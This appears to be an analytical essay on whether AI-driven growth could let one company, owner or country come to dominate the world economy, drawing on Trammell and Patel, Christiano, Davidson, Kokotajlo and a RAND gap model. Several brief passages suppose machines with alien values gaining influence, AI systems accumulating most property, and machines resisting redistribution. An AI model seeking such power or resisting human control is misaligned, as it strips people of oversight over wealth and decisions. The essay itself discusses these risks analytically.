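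Faster research does not necessarily lengthen a lead in months. If every company's research speeds up by the same amount once its models reach a given level, a follower six months behind still reaches each level six months after the leader. But the gap in capability widens. When progress is 14 points a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 7 points, and if progress becomes three times as fast, the gap is 21 points. The delay grows only if the leader has an advantage the follower will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or a way to stop others from copying.

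Companies can widen the gap by using their best models themselves before selling them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model in its strongest class, Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute had tested another Mythos-class model in April, when OpenAI held the public record, so public scores may have ranked the wrong company first for weeks. But a restricted model is not always stronger than the public one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in the public version.

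### What four years can show

The record since March 2023 is good evidence against rapid compounding in model quality under past conditions. OpenAI began almost a year ahead and lost its lead. If leads naturally doubled every year, that one should have been very hard to close.

If a lead compounded slowly, the growth would be nearly impossible to detect. A four-month lead that grew by 10% a year would still be less than six months after four years, and the measured delay between American and Chinese models has varied between four and 14 months.

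The three companies that have held the record could be pulling away from the rest of the world economy together, even as they overtake one another. Most of the history of these leads also comes from years when people did nearly all the research. AI agents began to do a substantial part of it only in 2026, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

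## A fully automated economy: Trammell and Patel's argument

Labour has so far always limited the growth of fortunes and countries, because more machines needed more people to work with them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens when machines no longer need people. They conclude that wealth will keep concentrating until a small group of owners holds almost everything. They think Piketty will probably be right about the future, although he was wrong about the past.

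Trammell and Patel attribute to Piketty the view that inequality tends to rise indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. But Piketty wrote in 2015 that inequality would converge to a finite level, so the claim of unlimited concentration is more Trammell and Patel's than Piketty's.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines can replace all labour. Every good and service either needs no human work or has a close substitute that needs none.
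2. Returns stop falling as capital accumulates. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but robots can swing any number of hammers.
3. Capital's share of income therefore rises towards one.
4. Some owners persistently save more than others, or earn higher returns.
5. Nothing resets fortunes, because heirs cannot squander them and no government redistributes them.
6. Ownership therefore concentrates without limit.

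The first three premises would make incomes very unequal, but inequality would not keep rising. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. It is above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which is of little use for making robots. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

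A frozen distribution like that would be harsh for people with no capital, but it could still be a balance of economic power because thousands of large owners would keep their positions. The conclusion that dominance would follow also depends on the fourth and fifth premises.

### How quickly fortunes would diverge

In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, an owner's growth rate is the return multiplied by the fraction of it that the owner reinvests. The size of the fortune makes no difference. For two owners who earn the same return,

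growth differential = return × difference in the fraction reinvested

In the gap equation, this is a lasting edge with λ at zero. Suppose that one owner reinvests 90% of the return and the other 70%:

| Return | Growth, reinvesting 70% | Growth, reinvesting 90% | Growth differential | Years from 1:1 to 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 1 point | 461 |
| 20% | 14% | 18% | 4 points | 115 |
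| 100% | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 23 |

Faster growth widens the gap between growth rates, even though nobody's habits have changed. A fortune that starts with a thousandth of the world's wealth would take 173 years to reach half if it grew four percentage points a year faster than the rest, but 35 years if it grew 20 points faster.

In every row, the ratio reaches 100:1 when the slower owner's fortune has grown ten-million-fold. If shortages of land or energy stopped growth after a thousandfold increase, the ratio would be only about 7:1. Wealth can therefore concentrate without limit only if growth is also unlimited or the gap can keep widening after growth ends.

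The table also assumes that owners reinvest the same fraction of their return when the return rises. At a 20% return, these two owners spend 2% and 6% of their wealth each year. If they still spent 2% and 6% at a 100% return, their wealth would grow by 98% and 94%, and the differential would stay at four points. Whether the differential widens depends on why the owners save differently. In standard models of saving, someone who is merely less patient spends a fixed extra share of their wealth each year, so a higher return does not widen the differential. It does widen if one owner loses interest in extra consumption sooner than the other.

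### New firms, heirs and poor countries

Trammell and Patel expect the largest fortunes to earn higher returns as well, which would make λ positive. Much of each year's growth comes from young firms that expand quickly while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that small investors cannot assess. Trammell and Patel do not treat the trend as certain to continue, because AI could make such companies easier to value.

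Trammell has since sounded less worried. He said on Patel's podcast (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, June 2026) that buying a share of the whole economy was already fairly easy and would probably get easier.

The point about founders may matter more. Today, a successful founder creates a new fortune that dilutes the old ones, and newcomers account for about half of the recent rise in the Forbes 400's share of wealth. Under full automation, the entrepreneur would be a machine that belongs to an existing owner, so new firms could still replace old ones without new families displacing the families that are already rich.

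Inheritance would then determine almost all of a person's wealth. Most people now build wealth by saving wages, and parents can help their children by educating them. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more owners to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly. They also expect charitable foundations to grow. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, so one that earned 20% could still grow by about 15% a year.

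For countries, Trammell and Patel rely on an argument that Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made in 2021. Poor countries can grow quickly because they have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods raise output a lot. If machines don't need workers, that advantage disappears. In the earlier example from Solow's model, the poor country had an eighth as much capital per worker as the rich one, and its capital grew by 23% a year while the rich country's grew by 2%. In an AK economy, if both countries saved the same share of their income, they would grow at the same rate and the poor country's income would stay at an eighth of the rich country's.

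Oil or minerals would help some countries, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income. Foreign investors could also build robot factories in poor countries, though most of the income would go abroad.

Trammell and Patel say that the poorest countries have on average outgrown the richest for about 75 years, which overstates the catch-up growth that would be lost. Average catch-up appeared only after 1990, was slow, and may already have stalled. Losing it would matter most to large countries that are still catching up, such as India. Trade might also keep countries' shares of the world economy from diverging, as in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, but one version of that model relies on a shortage of workers to limit each country's range of products.

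In the June podcast, Trammell advised developing countries to buy shares in the AI supply chain soon, perhaps through sovereign wealth funds. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thought this might be unnecessary if open models stay only six to nine months behind the best. Companies everywhere could then use AI much as they use electricity, and an ordinary share index would capture the gains.

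### The most patient owner

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about patience much earlier. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people were more patient than others, the patient ones would end up with all the wealth and everyone else would live at subsistence level. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Becker proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow against their future wages.

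Suppose the most patient household is willing to save as long as capital earns more than 3% a year, while all the others want at least 4%. When the return is above 4%, everyone saves, and the growing stock of capital pushes the return down. Once it falls below 4%, the others start to spend their capital while the patient household keeps buying more. The return settles at 3%, at which point the patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. The result holds no matter how small the difference in patience is.

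Capital becomes completely concentrated in this model even though returns fall and growth stops, so that result does not depend on an AK economy. The other households still earn most of the income through wages, but full automation would take that income away.

Several later models avoid the result by adding births or deaths. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new people keep arriving with no wealth, and find that less patient people can then hold capital too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the model economy to that outcome. In Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), people die and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, so no dynasty stays the most patient. Garleanu and Panageas find that no type of investor dominates when lifetimes are finite and all newborns start with the same resources.

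Death restrains wealth concentration less when returns are high, because it acts on a family's saving habits only once a generation at any growth rate, while the advantage from those habits compounds faster as returns rise. If a saving habit lasts one generation of 35 years, a family whose wealth grows four percentage points a year faster than others' multiplies its relative wealth by about four before the next heir takes over. A 20-point advantage multiplies it by about 1,100.

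### Investors and the Kelly rule

How much risk owners take also affects how fast their fortunes compound. Take a bet that wins 60% of the time, doubling the stake, and otherwise loses the stake. An investor who repeats it many times can expect these results:

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
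| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky investors win enormous sums. The typical investor does best by staking 20%, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Choosing the stake this way is called the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

Markets may favour investors who follow the Kelly rule. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that markets select for whichever rule gives the highest expected growth in an investor's share of wealth. If one investor saves at the highest rate and divides the savings among assets according to the true probabilities, that investor eventually owns everything. Trammell and Patel use a similar result. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, those who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly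 all the wealth.

Appetite for risk matters less if people choose how much to save, because a cautious investor can survive by saving more. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives. People with wrong beliefs in effect sell their claims on the events that actually happen.

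That theorem can fail in incomplete markets, where optimists can push asset prices so high that well-informed investors prefer to spend their money, and the optimists end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2008) explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the proof also requires total resources to stay within fixed bounds. An AK economy would outgrow any such bounds. If all owners used equally good AI advisers, their beliefs would differ little, so whose wealth grew faster would depend mainly on patience and risk-taking.

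### Why patient investors do not already own everything

If patient investors accumulate wealth faster than others, the most patient should own nearly everything by now. Christiano, whose response to Yudkowsky prompted the 2022 exchange about compounding power, examined this puzzle in a 2014 essay on machine intelligence and capital accumulation. He started from a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. In this model, patient investors gain share until they hold nearly everything, after which the distribution stops changing.

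Christiano attributed the model's failure mainly to the fact that the most important resource is people, whom nobody can own or fully shape. He listed four ways in which this weakens investors, and explained how AI might reverse each:

| Why investors lose influence today | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| Children do not reliably share their parents' values | Owners could choose the values of the machines they build |
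| An owner of 1% of capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most of the rest goes to wages | The owner of 1% of the machines would also receive 1% of the income from their work |
| Governments tax or seize large fortunes | Machines might win political representation and resist redistribution |
| Owners die, and their successors have somewhat different aims | A machine manager could keep the same aims indefinitely |

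He thought the outcome plausible but "very far from certain". He was perhaps most troubled that influence might also shift considerably during the transition, possibly in large part to machines with values alien to ours. Under the naive model, if all owners became equally patient, whatever distribution existed when machines replaced workers would persist. Either a balance or an imbalance at that moment could then last a very long time.

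The prediction about politics is the weakest of the four. Machines that gained the right to vote might support redistribution from their owners, especially if they had aims of their own.

In the June podcast, Trammell gave a simpler explanation of the puzzle. Some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that it was hard to hold a share of the whole economy before index funds existed, and suggested that the Rockefellers would be trillionaires if they had been able to do so. That estimate is too high. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled 2% of American output in 1918, and the same share today would be roughly $600 billion, which is still about 200 times what his grandson David had in 2014.

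### Would returns stay high?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may greatly raise capital's share of income, but in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) he objects that a share of 70% or 80% is very different from one of 100%. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital outgrows labour forever.

Depreciation makes endless accumulation harder. If savers want a return of 3% and the newest chips lose 30% of their value each year, an investment in those chips has to yield 33% a year before anyone will make it. The required yield doesn't fall as machines accumulate, and fast progress raises it by making old machines obsolete sooner.

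The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. If one grants the premise, that answers the point about labour's share, but not the one about depreciation. A better answer on depreciation is that chips lose value mostly because newer ones do more for the same money. The hurdle stays at 33%, but each dollar invested buys more computing power every year. Accumulation then stops only if the value of the machines' output falls as fast as the machines' price.

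Whether it does depends on what people want to buy. In the June podcast, Imas stressed that people value some services because a human provides them. In one of his experiments, people would pay much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When the print was one of 500 copies, the price of the human version fell sharply, but the price of the AI version did not change. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* similarly argues that people will keep paying for human company, art and entertainment. If owners soon have all the machine-made goods they want, most of their spending could go to wages.

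Trammell replied that machines also make new kinds of goods. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have expected people to get enough yurts, yoghurt and horses, and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy.

Wages for human services could spread income widely, but paying them slows the growth of wealth only for owners who buy a lot of those services. An owner who would always rather have another data centre than another concert spends less, so their wealth grows faster. Imas thought such preferences were unusual, because most rich people eventually want to spend their money or win admiration by giving it away. He conceded that a few exceptions might be enough. Competition for political or religious influence can also give people with ordinary tastes a reason to keep accumulating.

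Albrecht's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that workers will lose all their income than against the claim that ownership will concentrate. In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though returns fall and labour keeps its share.

### Would owners keep their property?

Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion follows from the premises, but that the premises leave out the most doubtful assumptions. These are that humans remain in control of advanced AI and continue to own most capital, and that everyone respects their property rights however large their holdings become. If AI systems could own property, they would probably invest it better than people and end up with most of it. If they could not, he doubts that an economy run by AI systems would work well.

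Trammell and Patel present their essay as exploring what follows if capital drives growth, so they need not claim that their assumptions are likely. But their proposals depend on a government that still answers to people who no longer have economic value. They suggest that ordinary people might keep political power because they could do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose criticism Mowshowitz endorses, expects people's capacity for useful violence to disappear along with their share of capital.

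Insecure property rights could help or harm a balance of economic power. A democratic majority might redistribute the largest fortunes, as Mowshowitz would expect if people kept control. A group that commanded a robot army might instead seize everyone else's wealth, which would produce dominance much faster than differences in saving would. If AI systems owned the wealth, it would still concentrate, because those that reinvested more would outgrow those that reinvested less.

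### Taxing capital and requiring spending

Trammell and Patel's main proposed remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. They think it would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because nobody would need a financial reward for working hard. But it would also do more economic damage, because in an AK economy less saving means permanently slower growth.

High returns would require a high wealth tax. Suppose that one family reinvests 90% of its returns and everyone else reinvests 70%. In the model of Berman and colleagues, the tax's proceeds are divided equally among everyone. To keep the family below half of all wealth, the annual tax rate must exceed half the difference between the two growth rates. The tax must therefore exceed 2% of wealth a year at a 20% return and 10% at a 100% return.

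Albrecht argues that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as labour still matters. Savers who won't accept a lower return will save less, so the capital stock will shrink until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers will then have less equipment and earn lower wages. International coordination would not prevent this, because people can avoid even a worldwide tax by consuming more. This is a serious harm during a long transition, but it matters less to a balance of economic power, because if the owners of the largest fortunes respond by spending them, the tax has still stopped those fortunes from growing.

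The economist Tom Holden objected that consumption matters, not wealth, so governments should tax consumption and leave investment alone. Trammell and Patel have since conceded that in an AK economy, a flat consumption tax paid back in equal sums would not distort saving. But it would not stop ownership from concentrating, because an owner who reinvests 99% of a 20% return spends only 0.2% of their wealth each year. Even a 100% tax on that spending would barely slow the growth of their wealth. Holden's tax could keep everyone comfortable, as could a small tax of almost any kind in such a rich economy, but a balance of economic power requires limits on who owns the capital.

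A spending requirement would address differences in saving directly. If owners had to spend at least 30% of their returns, nobody could gain an edge by reinvesting 90%. But spending is hard to define. Owners might count research or political campaigns as spending, and both can increase their power. Mowshowitz also warns that the rule could cause enormous waste.

Taxes on large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving, since people often leave money only because they died sooner than they expected, but they would raise little if the rich stopped dying. A tax on natural resources would not drive investment abroad, but it could raise only about 5% of income until resources became scarcer. Trammell and Patel also suggest helping small investors earn the same returns as large ones, for example by making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. That would reduce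 a positive λ but not differences in saving.

### Capital that can leave

A country that taxed capital heavily on its own would risk losing it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a 100% return, this would take about five months. Faster depreciation would shorten both times, because capital in the high-tax country would wear out without being replaced.

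Automation would also widen the choice of places to invest. Factories now have to be near workers with the right skills, but a factory run by robots could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or eventually in space.

Large countries can now pressure tax havens because the havens' economies are small. In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce. But if output depended only on capital, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

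## One country outgrowing the rest: Davidson's argument

Trammell and Patel argue that fortunes diverge because some owners save more than others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that one country could come to produce over 99% of world output even if no country had better policies or habits than another. His argument, published in the August 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, mainly requires that growth speed up as an economy gets larger.

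Davidson expects such superexponential growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do any work people can, with robots for physical tasks. Output could then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output. If machines only made more machines, growth would be fast but steady, as in an AK economy. Growth would accelerate if some machines also did research that made later machines more productive. He notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

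### The arithmetic of accelerating growth

If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change. For accelerating growth, Davidson uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years and k is the same for every country. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The formula goes to infinity when t reaches 1/(k × Y₀), which happens sooner for a larger economy.

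Suppose that two economies start at 60 and 40, and that the larger one initially grows by 3% a year:

| Share of the leader's time to infinity | Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60:40 |
| 50% | 17 | 120 | 60 | 6% | 3% | 67:33 |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86:14 |
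| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 6% | 98:2 |

The follower nearly triples its output but still becomes almost irrelevant. It follows the same path as the leader, always 17 years behind. The ratio between their outputs widens because 17 years of growth multiplies output by more when growth is faster. In the gap equation, this corresponds to a positive λ that increases as the economies grow.

No economy can produce infinite output, because energy and materials run short and machines take time to build other machines. How far the shares diverge therefore depends on how fast growth becomes before it meets these limits. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output never doubles faster than every ten years, a 14-year lead would make its economy at most 2.6 times as large as its rival's. If output comes to double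 every two years, the same lead would make it 128 times as large. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may be physically possible.

The formula also treats each country as if it grew alone. Today, large economies do not generally outgrow small ones, mainly because goods and ideas cross borders.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

Countries that trade freely with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves without it, they would outgrow it. Under the same formula, its share would fall below 5% by the time the others were 90% of the way to the date when the formula gives them infinite output. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that level, it could refuse to trade, or threaten to refuse unless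 others accepted terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output because Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1:3. An eightfold increase in that ratio would make it 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

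The result depends on the period and measure chosen. Half of those four centuries came before the factory system. In Maddison's figures, the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's rose 3.2-fold between 1700 and 1870, and 1.9-fold between 1820 and 1870. The same increases would take the United States to 52% and 39% of world output. The 15-fold rise in manufacturing between 1750 and 1880 would take it to 83%. Britain also started with about a hundredth of world output and could expand by selling to everyone else, whereas the rest of the world is only three times the size of the American economy. The comparison makes a large rise plausible but gives little reason to expect any particular figure.

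A bloc could reach half of world output sooner than a single country. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5%. But a bloc with such a slim majority would take a long time to become dominant. The formula would give it only 55% after its output had grown tenfold, and 75% after a hundredfold increase. It would also fall below half if almost any member left.

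No country makes everything it needs, either. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of total output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. If output were doubling every month, it would recover from a threefold loss in about seven weeks.

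But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with an output of 60 lost two thirds of it, and the rest of the world lost half of its 40, both would be left with 20. In Davidson's formula, a smaller economy also grows more slowly. If the leader broke off trade when it was growing by 30% a year, its growth would fall to 10%, and it would need almost seven years to recover. If it waited until it was growing by 300% a year, recovery would take eight months, but by then its rivals would have had longer to learn from it.

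### Whether followers could copy fast enough

The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is technology diffusion. If a follower can do everything the leader could do some time ago, the ratio between them equals the leader's growth over that time:

| Pace of growth | Ratio with a one-year lag | Six-month lag | One-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.002 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
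| Doubling every month | 4,096 | 64 | 2 |

A one-year lag is hardly noticeable today, but if output doubled every month, the leader would be about 4,000 times as large as the follower. To keep the ratio at two to one, the lag would have to fall to a month.

Davidson expects rivals to copy a lot unless someone works hard to prevent it. They can buy a robot or a chip and take it apart. Even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, which included a graph of its results, made similar systems easier to build. He also notes that most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German workers build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany.

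Private companies would have little reason to stop technology from spreading abroad. When an American firm sells advanced technology to a German one, both gain, but other foreign firms also learn from the product, which lowers America's future share of world output. If the whole country acted as a single seller, it could charge for that loss, but competing firms will not. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban many profitable sales. Davidson thinks that could happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the state. More likely, America and its allies might extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

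Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks much less deliberate effort would be needed. He argued in the LessWrong comments that copying would stay at human pace even if the leader's progress became a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He added that spying would become harder once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets.

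Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since AI would do both and a copier starts with clues such as the finished product. The two turned out to have different followers in mind. Kokotajlo meant people trying to understand machines designed by a superhuman AI, while Davidson meant a country with capable AI of its own or access to the leader's. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost a hundred times faster if countries such as Germany, France and Brazil had comparable AI, but did not expect them to get it in time. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's software research runs at a hundred times the normal pace, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers.

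Davidson accepted that a six-month gap of this kind could leave Germany unable to catch up by using Chinese AI. But he expected the rapid progress in AI software to run out, after which other countries would get systems about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still needed many years to multiply, those countries could catch up. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow so quickly that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful capital by then.

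Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to take over the world) corrects the 2019 argument in a way that gives Davidson some support. In its example, two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead, like the leader in Davidson's formula. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. A leader can avoid this only if it produces a large part of the world's progress itself and keeps it secret.

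Comin (2014) also found, in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, that copying has sped up before, but a shorter lag is enough to preserve the balance of power only if growth is not too fast. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If output doubled every year, a lag of that length would give the leader 1.5 times the follower's output. If output doubled every month, it would give the leader 128 times as much. The speed at which factories and robots can multiply therefore matters at least as much as the speed of copying.

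### What other countries could do

Fear of being left out of a later, smaller coalition might stop the first one from forming. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control 1% of output, and 51 of them agree to trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody ever outgrows anyone else.

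Davidson gives four reasons why this might not work. Coalition members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that makes a later split unlikely, or use AI to make promises they cannot break. Or the coalition might be a single country whose government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. One commenter doubted that a government could restrain its richest citizens, since its power over them comes from a population that would by then be relatively poor.

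Countries that fell behind might also remain safe. In an exchange Davidson posted under the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that America cannot dominate Russia or North Korea, though its economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted he had overlooked this, but thought that such a large economic lead would eventually bring technology that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If they are right, a ratio far short of 99:1 could end a balance of power.

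### Resources in space

Growth on Earth must eventually stop, and Davidson expects followers to catch up once the leader runs out of new technology to discover. The leader could avoid being caught by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured all of the sun's energy could in principle grow about a billionfold, or about 30 doublings.

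A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, in which case expanding into space would not raise its share. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output only because its technology was ahead, and it claimed 90% of the solar system's energy during that lead, its rivals could later copy all of its technology and still have only 10% of the energy.

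The leading country would increase its economic share if the first to reach space could take most of the resources there. If industry in space doubled every year, a country that started five years before its rival would have 32 times as much of it as the rival when the rival began. Davidson considers this first-mover advantage plausible but leaves the question open.

### One company against the world

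Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all the world's capacity for mental work. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. But if it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled only once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. Both calculations assume that the rest of the world does not grow.

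The available estimates are much closer to yearly doubling. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot factories built with current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using American data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Reaching even that pace would take years, since electricity generation in Binder's model takes about four years to double for the first time. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open.

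Davidson first bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI. He later decided that the nine months should start only when the company's AI software had stopped improving rapidly, because by then the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. That made him think the scenario more likely, though he said in the comments that he would still have bet against it. Other companies might also demand a large part of the profits. ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with a rival AI developer. Kokotajlo replied that the company could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers. Governments would have strong security reasons to intervene before any of this was complete.

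### Whether growth will accelerate

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios ranging from Daron Acemoglu's estimates, which imply a boost of about 0.12% a year, to Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the economy could grow by 30% a year or more.

Many economists who doubt that growth will explode point to tasks that machines cannot speed up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these "weak links". Their model assumes that one task is a poor substitute for another. With two tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, the model becomes

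output = 1 / (1/first task + 1/second task)

If both tasks are at 2, output is 1. If machines improve the first task a thousandfold, output slightly less than doubles, because the second task limits it.

Jones and Tonetti fitted the full model to American data since 1950. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI's work as the last weak link, which would limit growth even if machines did 99% of everything else.

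Binder thinks these limits matter less for physical production. If people were still needed for only one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a newer model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Without a large acceleration, Davidson's mechanism barely affects the balance of power. If the leader in the 60:40 example sped up only from 2% to 2.5% a year, the shares would move to 62:38. Very fast growth alone is not enough to keep shifting the balance. Binder's economy doubles every year but does not accelerate, because he assumes no new technology. A country that started two years before its rival would have four times the rival's output, and the ratio would then stay constant.

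Fast copying might prevent an acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell points out that in some growth models, inventors need a patent or trade secret to earn back the cost of their research. If followers could copy every invention within days, they would keep up with the leader, but it might not be profitable for anyone to invent much.

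## Two competing blocs: RAND's model

Davidson's argument requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. In a February 2026 RAND study, Sytsma examines whether a lead in AI can also grow because the leader uses AI more widely and spends the extra income on hardware. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The leader is then able to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

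### Three linked gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can replace human labour completely. It tracks their gaps in the quality of technology, in deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and in hardware (chips, data centres and power). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, as in the single gap equation, but here the gaps also affect one another:

yearly change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

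yearly change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × excess deployment gap

yearly change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The excess deployment gap is the amount, if any, by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. The usable deployment gap leaves out this excess, because AI without chips to run on produces no experience to learn from.

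| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ (phi, xi, psi) | The leader's head start in each area, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps to build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
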